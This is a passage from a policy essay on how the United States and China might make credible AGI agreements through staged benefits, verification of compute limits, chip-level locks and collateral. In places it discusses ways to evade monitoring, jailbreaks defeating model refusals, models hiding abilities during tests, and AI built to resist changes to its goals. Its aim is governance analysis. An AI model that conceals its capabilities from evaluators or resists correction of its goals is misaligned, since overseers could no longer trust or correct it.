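| Cost of what it gives | 4 | 5 |
| Gain from keeping the deal | 6 | 3 |
| Amount saved by cheating once | 4 | 5 |
| Later stages needed to make cheating a bad choice | 1 | 2 |

If the United States withheld its payment, it would save 4 but lose 6 in every later stage, because China would go back to racing. Expecting one more stage is therefore enough reason for the United States to pay. China would save 5 by cheating and lose 3 in each later stage, so it needs to expect at least two more stages to have enough reason to comply.

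If the two governments made the whole bargain at once, China would provide ten stages of restraint before the United States provided anything in return. China would have given up 50, and the United States could save 40 by breaking its word. In the staged version, China never risks more than 5 at a time, which could help the two governments avoid the deadlock of 1946.

In the last stage, neither side has any future gains to lose, so both will cheat. If they know which stage will be the last, they will expect this and have no reason to keep the deal in the stage before it either. The same reasoning can then lead them to cheat in every earlier stage. The exchange is more stable if neither side knows when it will end. With the values in the table, the deal holds as long as each stage has at least a 62.5 percent chance of being followed by another.

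AGI could end the exchange even if no end date were set. If the United States gained such a large lead that Chinese restraint was worth only 1 to it, it would no longer give up 4 in return. It would keep sharing benefits only if AGI had also reduced what it gave up by sharing them to less than 1. This is a reason to promise benefits that AGI could make easy to provide, such as medical research and access to civilian models.

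China could also hold on to things that the United States would still want. It has factories, minerals and a large market, and its help would be useful against terrorists who used AI to design a disease. It could keep its data centers and researchers ready to resume work, though this would be a weak threat if it were already far behind. (A stock of American-owned chips abroad might serve as collateral.)

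The early stages also carry risks for the United States. Computing power it supplies could help China cheat, and Dennis and colleagues point out that closing the gap may tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise avoid. It would be safer to begin with money or narrow medical tools and rent out small amounts of computing power later.

### Atoms for Peace

Aschenbrenner bases his offer on how the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons, which he calls the only approach shown to work. That approach began with President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, farming and medicine.

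The shared stockpile never became important, but the United States provided substantial help through agreements with dozens of individual countries. It supplied research reactors and enriched uranium, trained foreign scientists and released technical information it had kept secret.

Some of this aid spread the ability to make bombs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, warned Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1954 that reactors for peaceful use would also produce material for weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor in a 1974 nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful. The United States also supplied research reactors to Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. These reactors probably helped train the people who worked on the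 three countries' bombs, though they did not produce the material for them.

The United States could stop supplying fuel more easily than it could take back knowledge. In 1963 it had agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, in western India. After the Indian test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred most nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. American supplies to Tarapur ended, and France took over in 1982. Americans could see this as a proper response to a broken promise, and Indians could see it as a breach of contract. An AI pledge could end the same way if a later Congress added conditions that China had never accepted.

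The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more general. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today, so the bargain deserves some credit. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) explains that the United States offered its partners extended deterrence as well as technology, promising to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary in exchange for their commitment to go without their own. West Germany and Japan received this protection along with their reactors, but the United States could hardly offer the same to China, a rival that would want protection from the United States itself.

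The precedent has an even more serious weakness as a model for a deal with China. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear weapons, while Aschenbrenner's deal would require China to give up the technology he thinks its security will depend on. Atoms for Peace also did little to reassure Moscow, while the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 nuclear weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The history is therefore better evidence that benefits can help keep partners and smaller states out of a race than that they can persuade a main rival to leave one.

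### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan responded by offering to share the technology with the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States. In a letter of July 1986 he proposed several more years of research, after which a side that wanted to deploy a shield would have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, either side could deploy a shield.

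Reagan repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at the Reykjavik summit that October, but Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously. According to the records of the meeting, he pointed out that the United States would not share oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy equipment. He said that sharing missile defense would be "a second American revolution." Reagan answered that he would have rejected the program if he had thought it could not be shared.

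Reagan probably meant it. But he was due to leave office in January 1989, years before any shield could be ready, so the decision to share it would have belonged to his successors. They would have had to give their main adversary some of the country's most sensitive military technology, which would also have helped Soviet engineers find ways to defeat the shield. Gorbachev asked instead that testing be confined to laboratories for ten years, starting immediately. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, but only after Gorbachev stopped making limits on missile defense a condition.

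Gorbachev judged the promise by what the United States was already willing to share. China could judge an American pledge about AGI the same way, and export controls on advanced chips would count against it. But there are small examples of sharing. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Sharing this data costs little and helps both countries, and China can confirm that it arrives. A few years of similar sharing in medicine or other civilian uses of AI would give Beijing more reason to believe a larger pledge.

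## Offers of verification

China could tell whether a promised payment or medicine had arrived, but not what an American AGI project was training inside a guarded building. A promise to limit that work would therefore need verification.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) excludes promises about beliefs and intentions because they leave nothing to check. A pledge never to use AGI to dominate another state is mostly a promise about intentions, so a government that wants to offer verification has to turn it into a limit on something physical. Most proposals would limit computing power, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, and chips are easier to count than ideas or data. Limits on military uses are harder to check because military and civilian AI look so similar. A limit on computing power is still only a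 substitute for the pledge, since a state could respect it fully and do harm with the AI it built within the rules.

### What a rival has to be able to check

A rival has to check that the data centers it knows about obey the limits and that there are no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways to cheat. The owner of a known data center might lie about the work done there, report the work truthfully and hope that inspectors overlook a violation, use some of the chips for work it never reports, or build a secret data center elsewhere.

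A cheater will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports but only 20 percent of secret data centers, the cheater will build a secret data center, and the stronger check on reports will make no difference.

Secret data centers are the hardest problem because inspectors have to show that none exist, and finding none may only mean that they looked in the wrong places. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research center and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings on the same site.

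It is also hard to verify how known data centers are used, because computation leaves no physical trace. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, contrast this with uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference in a sample. A chip used for a forbidden training run is physically the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The evidence is in the data that passed through the chip, which the owner can delete.

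Nuclear inspectors can estimate a state's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, and schedule their visits accordingly. Nobody can reliably make a comparable estimate for AI, because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly and researchers cannot predict well what a given amount of computing will produce.

### Finding the computers

The obvious first step is to track AI chips. Governments would declare their large data centers, and an international body would keep a register of AI chips and follow them from the factory until they were destroyed. This would reveal whether large numbers of chips had gone missing. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, which makes tracking them more practical.

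*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also proposes stationing representatives of rival blocs in the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices for tampering. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and a cheater slips in 1,000 altered ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 100 altered devices, it is less than 10 percent. Sampling therefore works against large-scale cheating but not against small thefts or alterations.

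A state could also cheat by buying chips through front companies, reporting working chips as broken, or hiding chips it owned before the agreement. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China despite American export controls. Counting chips needs no new technology, but governments would have to set up the register and track down millions of chips already sold.

Satellites and power monitoring can find undeclared data centers. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity, and its cooling equipment and power lines are hard to hide. A site with 1,000 chips needs only one to two megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. A state that wanted to cheat could put the chips inside such a factory, generate its own power, or spread the work over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that a state could train a large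 model across many sites with little loss of efficiency. This method of verification is the most mature, because intelligence agencies have used satellites for decades and do not need the other side's consent, but it cannot show what the chips in a building are doing.

Inspectors could enter a data center, count the chips and compare them with the register. If they could also demand entry to undeclared sites, they could follow up a suspicious satellite image. The host might delay them at the gate while workers remove equipment, although Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have long experience of such visits, but inspectors still lack a right of entry to AI data centers and a way to learn something useful once they are there.

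### Checking what the computers are doing

Devices outside the chips could monitor their use. A network tap records a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and sensors measure how much power the chips use. Training a large model makes chips exchange data constantly, so inspectors may be able to tell from the traffic if an owner falsely claims to have only run finished models. They can also use the power readings to estimate roughly how much work the chips did in total and compare it with what the owner reported.

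An owner could respond by declaring a slow, wasteful program and using the spare capacity to hide a forbidden one, or by tampering with the devices. Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of concentrated effort, but that verifying compliance with rules on data centers at scale would take a few years.

By mid-2026 this work had reached the stage of small pilots, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes its results even when the methods fail. That is the right kind of test, but a rack holds dozens of chips, while the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands.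 (Amodo also has an interest in demand for the tools it builds.)

The chips could instead keep records of their own work. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a program process data that the computer's operator cannot read and then certify the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model for safety. Such records would give inspectors the most direct view of a chip's activity, if inspectors could trust the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite a graduate student who, in 2020, used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security rating.

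Replacing insecure chips would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, only about as many data-center chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Harack and colleagues expect any new feature to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Some designs would also make chips refuse forbidden work, which raises the separate question of who controls the restrictions.

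Inspectors can also repeat part of the training. The owner hands over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The inspectors then rerun a random segment on chips they trust and check whether they get the same result. This can expose a false account of how the owner trained a model. Computers do not always reproduce a result exactly, so the inspectors have to allow for small differences, which a cheater might exploit. Researchers have also found ways to fake records of training that never took place. The technique is still experimental. It also cannot detect work that the owner left out of its records, so Baker and colleagues combine it with power sensors.

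### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a forbidden project can reveal any of the four kinds of cheating, including a secret data center. An agreement could let inspectors interview engineers in private and could reward and protect those who report violations. Governments could start these measures quickly because they need no new technology.

A state can undermine verification that relies on staff testimony by choosing loyal staff, coaching them and punishing anyone who talks. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet its scale stayed secret until one of them defected. A modern AGI project might employ far fewer people, especially if AI systems did most of the research.

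Using several methods together would make it easier to catch violations. If three independent methods each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5 percent. But a government that controlled a site might defeat all three at once. Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but they expect the layers that rely on devices and chip features to be easy to get around until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data-center computing, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort.

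### What inspection gives away

A more thorough inspection also lets a hostile government learn more about the state being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement requires a level of openness that would expose cheating without endangering the inspected state, and in many rivalries no such level exists. They find evidence for this in the Cold War, great-power competition before the Second World War, and Iraq after the Gulf War.

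Iraq shows why a government might worry that inspections would be used to spy on it. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those services' buildings the month before.

An AGI project would have to guard against both theft and attack. A thief who copied a model's weights would have most of what the project had spent billions of dollars to produce. Knowledge of a data center's power supply, cooling and network could help a saboteur disable the center. Monitoring devices might also contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage.

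The location of a large data center is less sensitive, since companies often announce where they are building and the sites are visible to satellites. Baker and colleagues add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each country also had submarines that the other could not find, so revealing its bases did not leave it defenseless. A project that depended on two or three data centers would have no hidden ones to fall back on. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers built in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued.

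Other measures could reduce what inspectors learn by accident. Governments could keep AI data centers away from secret military equipment and delay some checks until the information they reveal is less useful. The two sides could design the monitoring devices together, publish the plans and limit how much data each device can send. These measures make the conflict between openness and security less severe for AI than it was for uranium mines in 1946, because a computer can check secret information and report only whether a rule has been broken.

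### The terms of a draft ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has some of the most specific verification terms. It measures training in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
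| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, and would begin by establishing whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. The United States and China would jointly lead the agreement, but each would also make its own checks.

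The draft also prohibits some research, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. It cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as many three years earlier. Inspectors would interview researchers and examine the training runs that the agreement permits. An unfamiliar method in one of those runs would be evidence of forbidden research. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes interviews practical, though they would mean close surveillance of an entire profession.

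The draft concedes that verification might leak sensitive information. Its terms are also designed to stop the race, so an American AGI project could not continue under them. A government that wanted to keep its project would have to negotiate much higher limits, and its rival would then watch the project approach AGI within the agreed limits.

### Checking the ban without revealing the model

Suppose that China wants to confirm that an American data center with 10,000 H100s is obeying the limit of 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes

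10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days.

The whole data center could therefore reach the limit in about three days. Sixteen chips would need about five years, which helps explain why the draft sets the limit for unmonitored sites so low.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to check such a site without giving away its secrets. A version for this case might have five steps:

1. **Record.** Devices that both governments have examined make a digital fingerprint of the data entering and leaving the chips. The fingerprint (technically a cryptographic commitment) is a short string of characters that does not reveal the data but will no longer match if anyone changes it.
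2. **Declare.** The United States lists every job the chips have done. Each training job must start from nothing or from a model already on the list, so that the operator cannot divide one forbidden run into several legal ones.
3. **Choose.** Every month, Chinese inspectors pick 50 equal segments of the work at random. They choose only after the devices have made the fingerprints, so it is too late to alter the records.
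4. **Repeat.** The United States sends the encrypted records of those segments to a neutral data center, which the two governments have built and guard together. Its computers compare the records with the fingerprints, run the segments again and count the operations.
5. **Report.** Only the words "pass," "fail" or "unclear" leave the building. American guards watch what goes out, and Chinese guards make sure that nobody interferes with the computers.

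The 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days of work in a month, and a forbidden run would take up nearly 10 percent of that capacity. If the operator disguised the run as permitted work, the chance that 50 random segments would include at least one false record is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 percent. If the operator spread the run over a year, less than 1 percent of the records would be false, but the inspectors would check 600 segments in that time and would still have about a 99 percent chance of finding a false one. China would learn how many chips the site had and how much work they did, but would not see the weights, the training data or the code.

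These figures hold only if repeating a segment always exposes a false record, which is not yet true. The operator might also leave the forbidden run out of the records, and then only the power sensors could reveal it. If the sensors can account for the chips' work only to within 5 percent, the operator could secretly use the equivalent of 500 chips and reach the limit in 58 days.

With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the same trick would take about 16 years. At a large data center, a high limit is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, but it allows much more powerful AI. The neutral data center, which nobody has built, would be a target for spies because it would handle both countries' most valuable secrets.

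Nor would any of the five steps find a secret data center. One with 1,000 chips could complete the forbidden run in a month.

### One-sided offers and reciprocal inspection

The United States could invite Chinese inspectors into its project without asking for anything in return. This would be quicker to arrange than a treaty, and it could correct exaggerated fears if the project was far from success. But if the project was close, Beijing would learn from the inspectors that it had little time left to attack.

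Inspection also lets a rival see what a state is doing without committing that state to continue. The United States could expel the inspectors once it no longer needed China's restraint. The expulsion would warn China, but too late if China needed six months to respond and the project needed only two to finish.

A one-sided limit on American AI would face strong opposition in Washington. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one country would not work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation with China may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserve the American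 lead. That might protect the United States from a Chinese AGI, but it would not reassure China about an American one.

Under a reciprocal regime, each country would inspect the other and be inspected in return. Each would want monitoring devices that could not spy, because the other's devices would be in its own data centers. Equal rules could still favor one side. If both countries stopped training larger models today, the United States would keep its lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also give Beijing more reason to doubt that complying would bring relief.

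The two countries could begin by verifying a claim that matters less to the balance between them. Amodo's examples include proving that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Each government could accept that check at one or two sites without revealing its best model or agreeing on who should be ahead.

### Building the tools before the treaty

Verification methods need testing long before anyone relies on them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes doing this in a project separate from the AGI project. It could be based at Sandia, a national laboratory that already works on remote sensing and verification. The staff would study, for example, whether a data center's energy use can reveal an unauthorized training run. They would need less strict security clearances than the AGI project's staff, because tools for checking a model are less sensitive than the model. That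 would make it easier to bring in outside experts and foreign partners, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI program. The government could also contract Nvidia to develop chips with verification features.

The separation is sensible, but it could go too far. The staff would eventually have to try their tools on the AGI project's own computers, and China would have little reason to trust a method that only Americans had designed and tested.

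The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this difficulty in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had still not ratified the treaty by 1988, partly because American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Experts disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from the shaking it caused.

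In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to Nevada to measure an American nuclear test. The next month American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. They used seismic readings and a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it did so showed the size of the blast. The two governments signed new verification terms in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

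The experiment let each side test its verification methods on the other's real weapons before relying on those methods. It was limited to a narrow question about a single number. Seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away, but a training run sends out no such signal. The treaty took 16 years to come into force, and an agreement about AGI might not have that long.

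A trial of AI verification could start with a few hundred chips in each country. Each side would train a harmless model while the other monitored it, and would sometimes break the rules on purpose to see whether the monitors noticed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly recommends exercises in which experts look for ways that a state might evade inspection. Failures in such a trial would do little harm, and both governments would learn from them which methods they should not yet trust.

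### What leaders said in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. IFP recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for each leading company to admit outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. He described this as the key step for making commitments verifiable, and Anthropic promised to take it whatever its competitors did. Coordination with China would come in a later step, which he said must take the difficulty of verification seriously.

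In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the channel for reporting incidents. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are consistent if he thinks nobody can meet that condition yet.

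Evaluators inside American companies will not reassure Beijing by themselves, because China did not choose them and has no reason to trust their reports. They could still show how much an outsider can learn about a model without endangering a company's secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside checks.

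Neither Washington nor Beijing has gone as far as these proposals. The terms they announced in September commit them to talks and an incident channel, but not to inspections. A joint experiment on a few hundred chips would fit within those talks, because taking part would not require either country to limit its AI.

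## Collateral and technical locks

An inspector can report that the United States is about to break a promise but cannot stop it. Some proposals would bind a government even after it no longer wanted to keep its promise, either by making domination technically impossible or by attaching a penalty to it that no later president could cancel. Patell and Guest describe most of these proposals and warn that the strongest depend on technology that does not exist yet.

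### AI that cannot or will not help

Under a foreclosure guarantee, developers could make sure that their AI systems lacked the abilities most likely to give a decisive advantage, such as designing new superweapons. Alternatively, the systems could have those abilities but refuse to use them against another state's sovereignty, whoever gave the order. A rival that fully trusted either guarantee would have no reason to fear conquest.

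Neither guarantee is possible today. Dangerous abilities tend to develop along with useful ones, so developers would have to find and suppress them in each new system. Refusals are unreliable because users keep finding ways to make AI systems do what their developers forbade. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train its safeguards away, and in a national project the American government would have the weights. China would therefore need evidence that a model refused to help with conquest, that nobody had retrained it since, and that no other powerful model existed.

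A state could also get around the guarantee by using civilian inventions that the model helped create. A model that refuses all military work might still help oceanographers design much better underwater sensors, which the US Navy could use to track Chinese missile submarines without asking the model for anything. To prevent this, developers would have to keep AI out of much useful science.

AI systems help build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of preserving the guarantee, it would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten handovers. Patell and Guest consider a system that would help build only successors with the same guarantee. But people need to be able to change an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and this design would deliberately make that harder. Someone could also use the same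 technique to lock in malicious principles.

### Sovereignty clauses in model specifications

A model specification is a developer's document setting out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to it and training models to comply. If this worked perfectly in every American system, it would be a foreclosure guarantee. With present training methods, it would be closer to a public promise with some practical obstacles to breaking it.

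The government could add to those obstacles by auditing any removal of the clause, limiting who may use a model without it, and requiring a public process for changing the text. An official planning an attack would then have to involve more people, any of whom might object.

The military could still avoid the clause by using a separate model with a different specification on a classified network, where China could not see it. A company that added the clause to a military model on its own might also violate the June 2026 memorandum's ban on unapproved changes to military AI, so the government would probably have to order the clause. The government would also have to decide what counts as a violation. For example, a model might have to judge whether jamming Chinese satellites during a blockade of Taiwan violated China's sovereignty or protected Taiwan.

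### Chips that enforce agreed rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the rules into the chips. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that could read all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could confirm that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact figure, and could block work that broke the rules.

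If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to sign its reports. It could also ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that visible signs of tampering are enough for verification. But a guarantee about future use requires chips that permanently disable themselves before an attacker can get around the rules.

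The system could bind later governments by controlling updates. In an arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, all the major states in the agreement must digitally sign every change to the rules. A new American president therefore could not lift the limits on chips in American data centers without China's signature. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current version stops working. A majority can extend the existing version, so one government cannot shut down the chips by refusing to sign.

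A chip cannot detect how people will use its results. The same computation can find a weakness in a computer system whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip would have difficulty detecting even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Chips are therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on training than a promise not to dominate anyone.

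Each bloc would also worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. To address this, every device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, or put one enclosure inside another.

A state could leave the agreement gradually by making ordinary AI chips again, although no country now has a complete supply chain for the most advanced ones. It might also have kept chips from before the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concludes that hidden computing capacity is the weakest point. It cites research that could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them.

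The most dangerous failure would remove the limits on only one side. If the United States secretly found a way to disable the rules on its own chips and then refused to sign the update that would fix the flaw, China would still be under limits that no longer applied to the United States. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because each side could stop complying as soon as it caught the other cheating.

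Their model of such agreements suggests that cooperation can last if the first state to break the agreement has no more than a 75 percent chance of winning the race, the race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and neither state values victory much more than 1.5 times as highly as the existing balance of power. At these limits, if the agreement is worth 100, victory 150, and defeat or catastrophe zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 150, or about 101, slightly more than keeping it. The agreement then holds only if the states consider a catastrophe worse than defeat. A government that expected AGI to make its victory nearly certain would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

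### Using chips to preserve a balance of power

Aarne and Petrie also consider using the chips to stop any state from getting too far ahead. The simplest method is to limit the computing that goes into each model. Better algorithms would still let a state do more within the limit, and a state with more chips could find those algorithms faster. Limiting what models can do would be more direct, but developers might train a model to hide its abilities during tests.

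States could instead share the leading model. The country that built it would send an encrypted copy to chips in the other country, where people could use it privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The builder could not withdraw the copy later. This would remove one weakness of ordinary promises of AI access, which is that the provider can cut off access at any time.

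Another possibility is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding an operating license. Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use this power often, but they think it would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share. It would also allow China to shut down American businesses and hospitals that relied on the licensed chips, so Washington would have reason to fear the arrangement too.

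A leading state would much rather promise to respect others' sovereignty than preserve a balance of power, because the promise would let it keep its lead. A lagging state would prefer the balance, because if it accepts a promise about sovereignty now, it may be too weak to ask for more when someone invents a weapon that the promise does not cover. A guaranteed balance would address China's fears better, but it would require the United States to give up much of what a national AGI project is supposed to achieve.

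### Computing capacity as a forfeit

The United States could also place something valuable in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. Enemies have used escrow before. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, and Algeria released the money once 52 American hostages had left Iran. That exchange was over within hours, but a promise not to dominate China would have to last for years.

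If the United States got its collateral back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as collateral, because their owner can use them remotely. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country over which it had little control and run its models on them indefinitely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

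The host could also return the chips a set number of years after the United States reached some milestone in AI. China would have those years to catch up or negotiate a new settlement. But the two governments would have to agree on when the United States had reached the milestone, and a secret project could hide it.

The forfeit needed to deter the United States from breaking its promise depends on how much it would gain from domination and how likely it is to rescue the chips. If the forfeit is worth *m* and the chance of rescuing it is *s*, the expected loss from breaking the promise is *m*(1 − *s*). This loss must at least equal the gain, *V_D*, so the forfeit must be worth at least *V_D* ÷ (1 − *s*). For example, a gain of 50 and a 60 percent chance of rescue would require a forfeit of at least 125.

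A smaller forfeit may still persuade an uncertain rival to wait. In the earlier example, state B thought there was a one-in-four chance that A would gain a decisive advantage and an even chance that A would then want to abuse it. Suppose B attacks if the total risk is above 10 percent. Suppose also that B thinks an aggressive A's gain from domination is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 200, and that A places chips worth 60 in escrow.

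| Chance that A rescues the chips | Expected loss to A | Gains this would deter | B's estimate of the risk | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 20 and 50 | 4.2% | Wait |
| 60% | 24 | 20 | 8.3% | Wait |
| 90% | 6 | None | 12.5% | Attack |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on whether the chips can be rescued. A state strong enough to dominate China might also be able to take its chips back from a small neutral country. If the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the United States would have to surprise both China and the host at once, which is harder. But a gradual takeover through cyberattacks and political manipulation might never give the host a clear moment to act.

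The collateral would also matter less as AGI made the United States richer. If the chips abroad made up 20 percent of American computing capacity and the total doubled every year, they would make up only 2.5 percent after three years, so the United States would have to keep adding to them. Patell and Guest also mention using collateral that AGI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts, but a government bent on conquest seems unlikely to hold back to save them.

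A state may fail to replenish a forfeit as it promised. The 1981 settlement required Iran to keep at least $500 million in a second account that paid American claims, but Iran let the balance fall below that level in the 1990s. The arrangement would also create dangers for the United States, because the host would physically control chips that ran some of America's best models, and China could bribe or threaten the host to seize them without cause.

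### Weapons that fire only after an attack

In 1986, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. A shield might fire only after its sensors confirmed that an enemy had struck first.

China would need to know that the limits worked, that American engineers could not remove them, and that the United States had few weapons that lacked them. If it had many, a purely defensive system could make those weapons more dangerous by protecting the United States from retaliation, as Soviet leaders feared Reagan's missile shield would.

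Both sides would also have reasons to deceive the sensors. The United States could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, while China could hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would favor the conditions it secretly knew how to fake. Geographical limits are simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But such a missile could not be used to retaliate either, so the United States would hardly accept that limit on the weapons it relies on for deterrence.

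Aarne and Petrie imagine training an AI-controlled drone to refuse offensive missions, which they count among the most speculative ideas in their work. They acknowledge that "defense" is hard to define, because an army may claim to be defending itself when it destroys missile launchers on enemy territory. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Locks on nuclear weapons are a weak precedent because they restrain individual officers but not the government that holds the codes.

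### Automatic punishment and the Iran snapback

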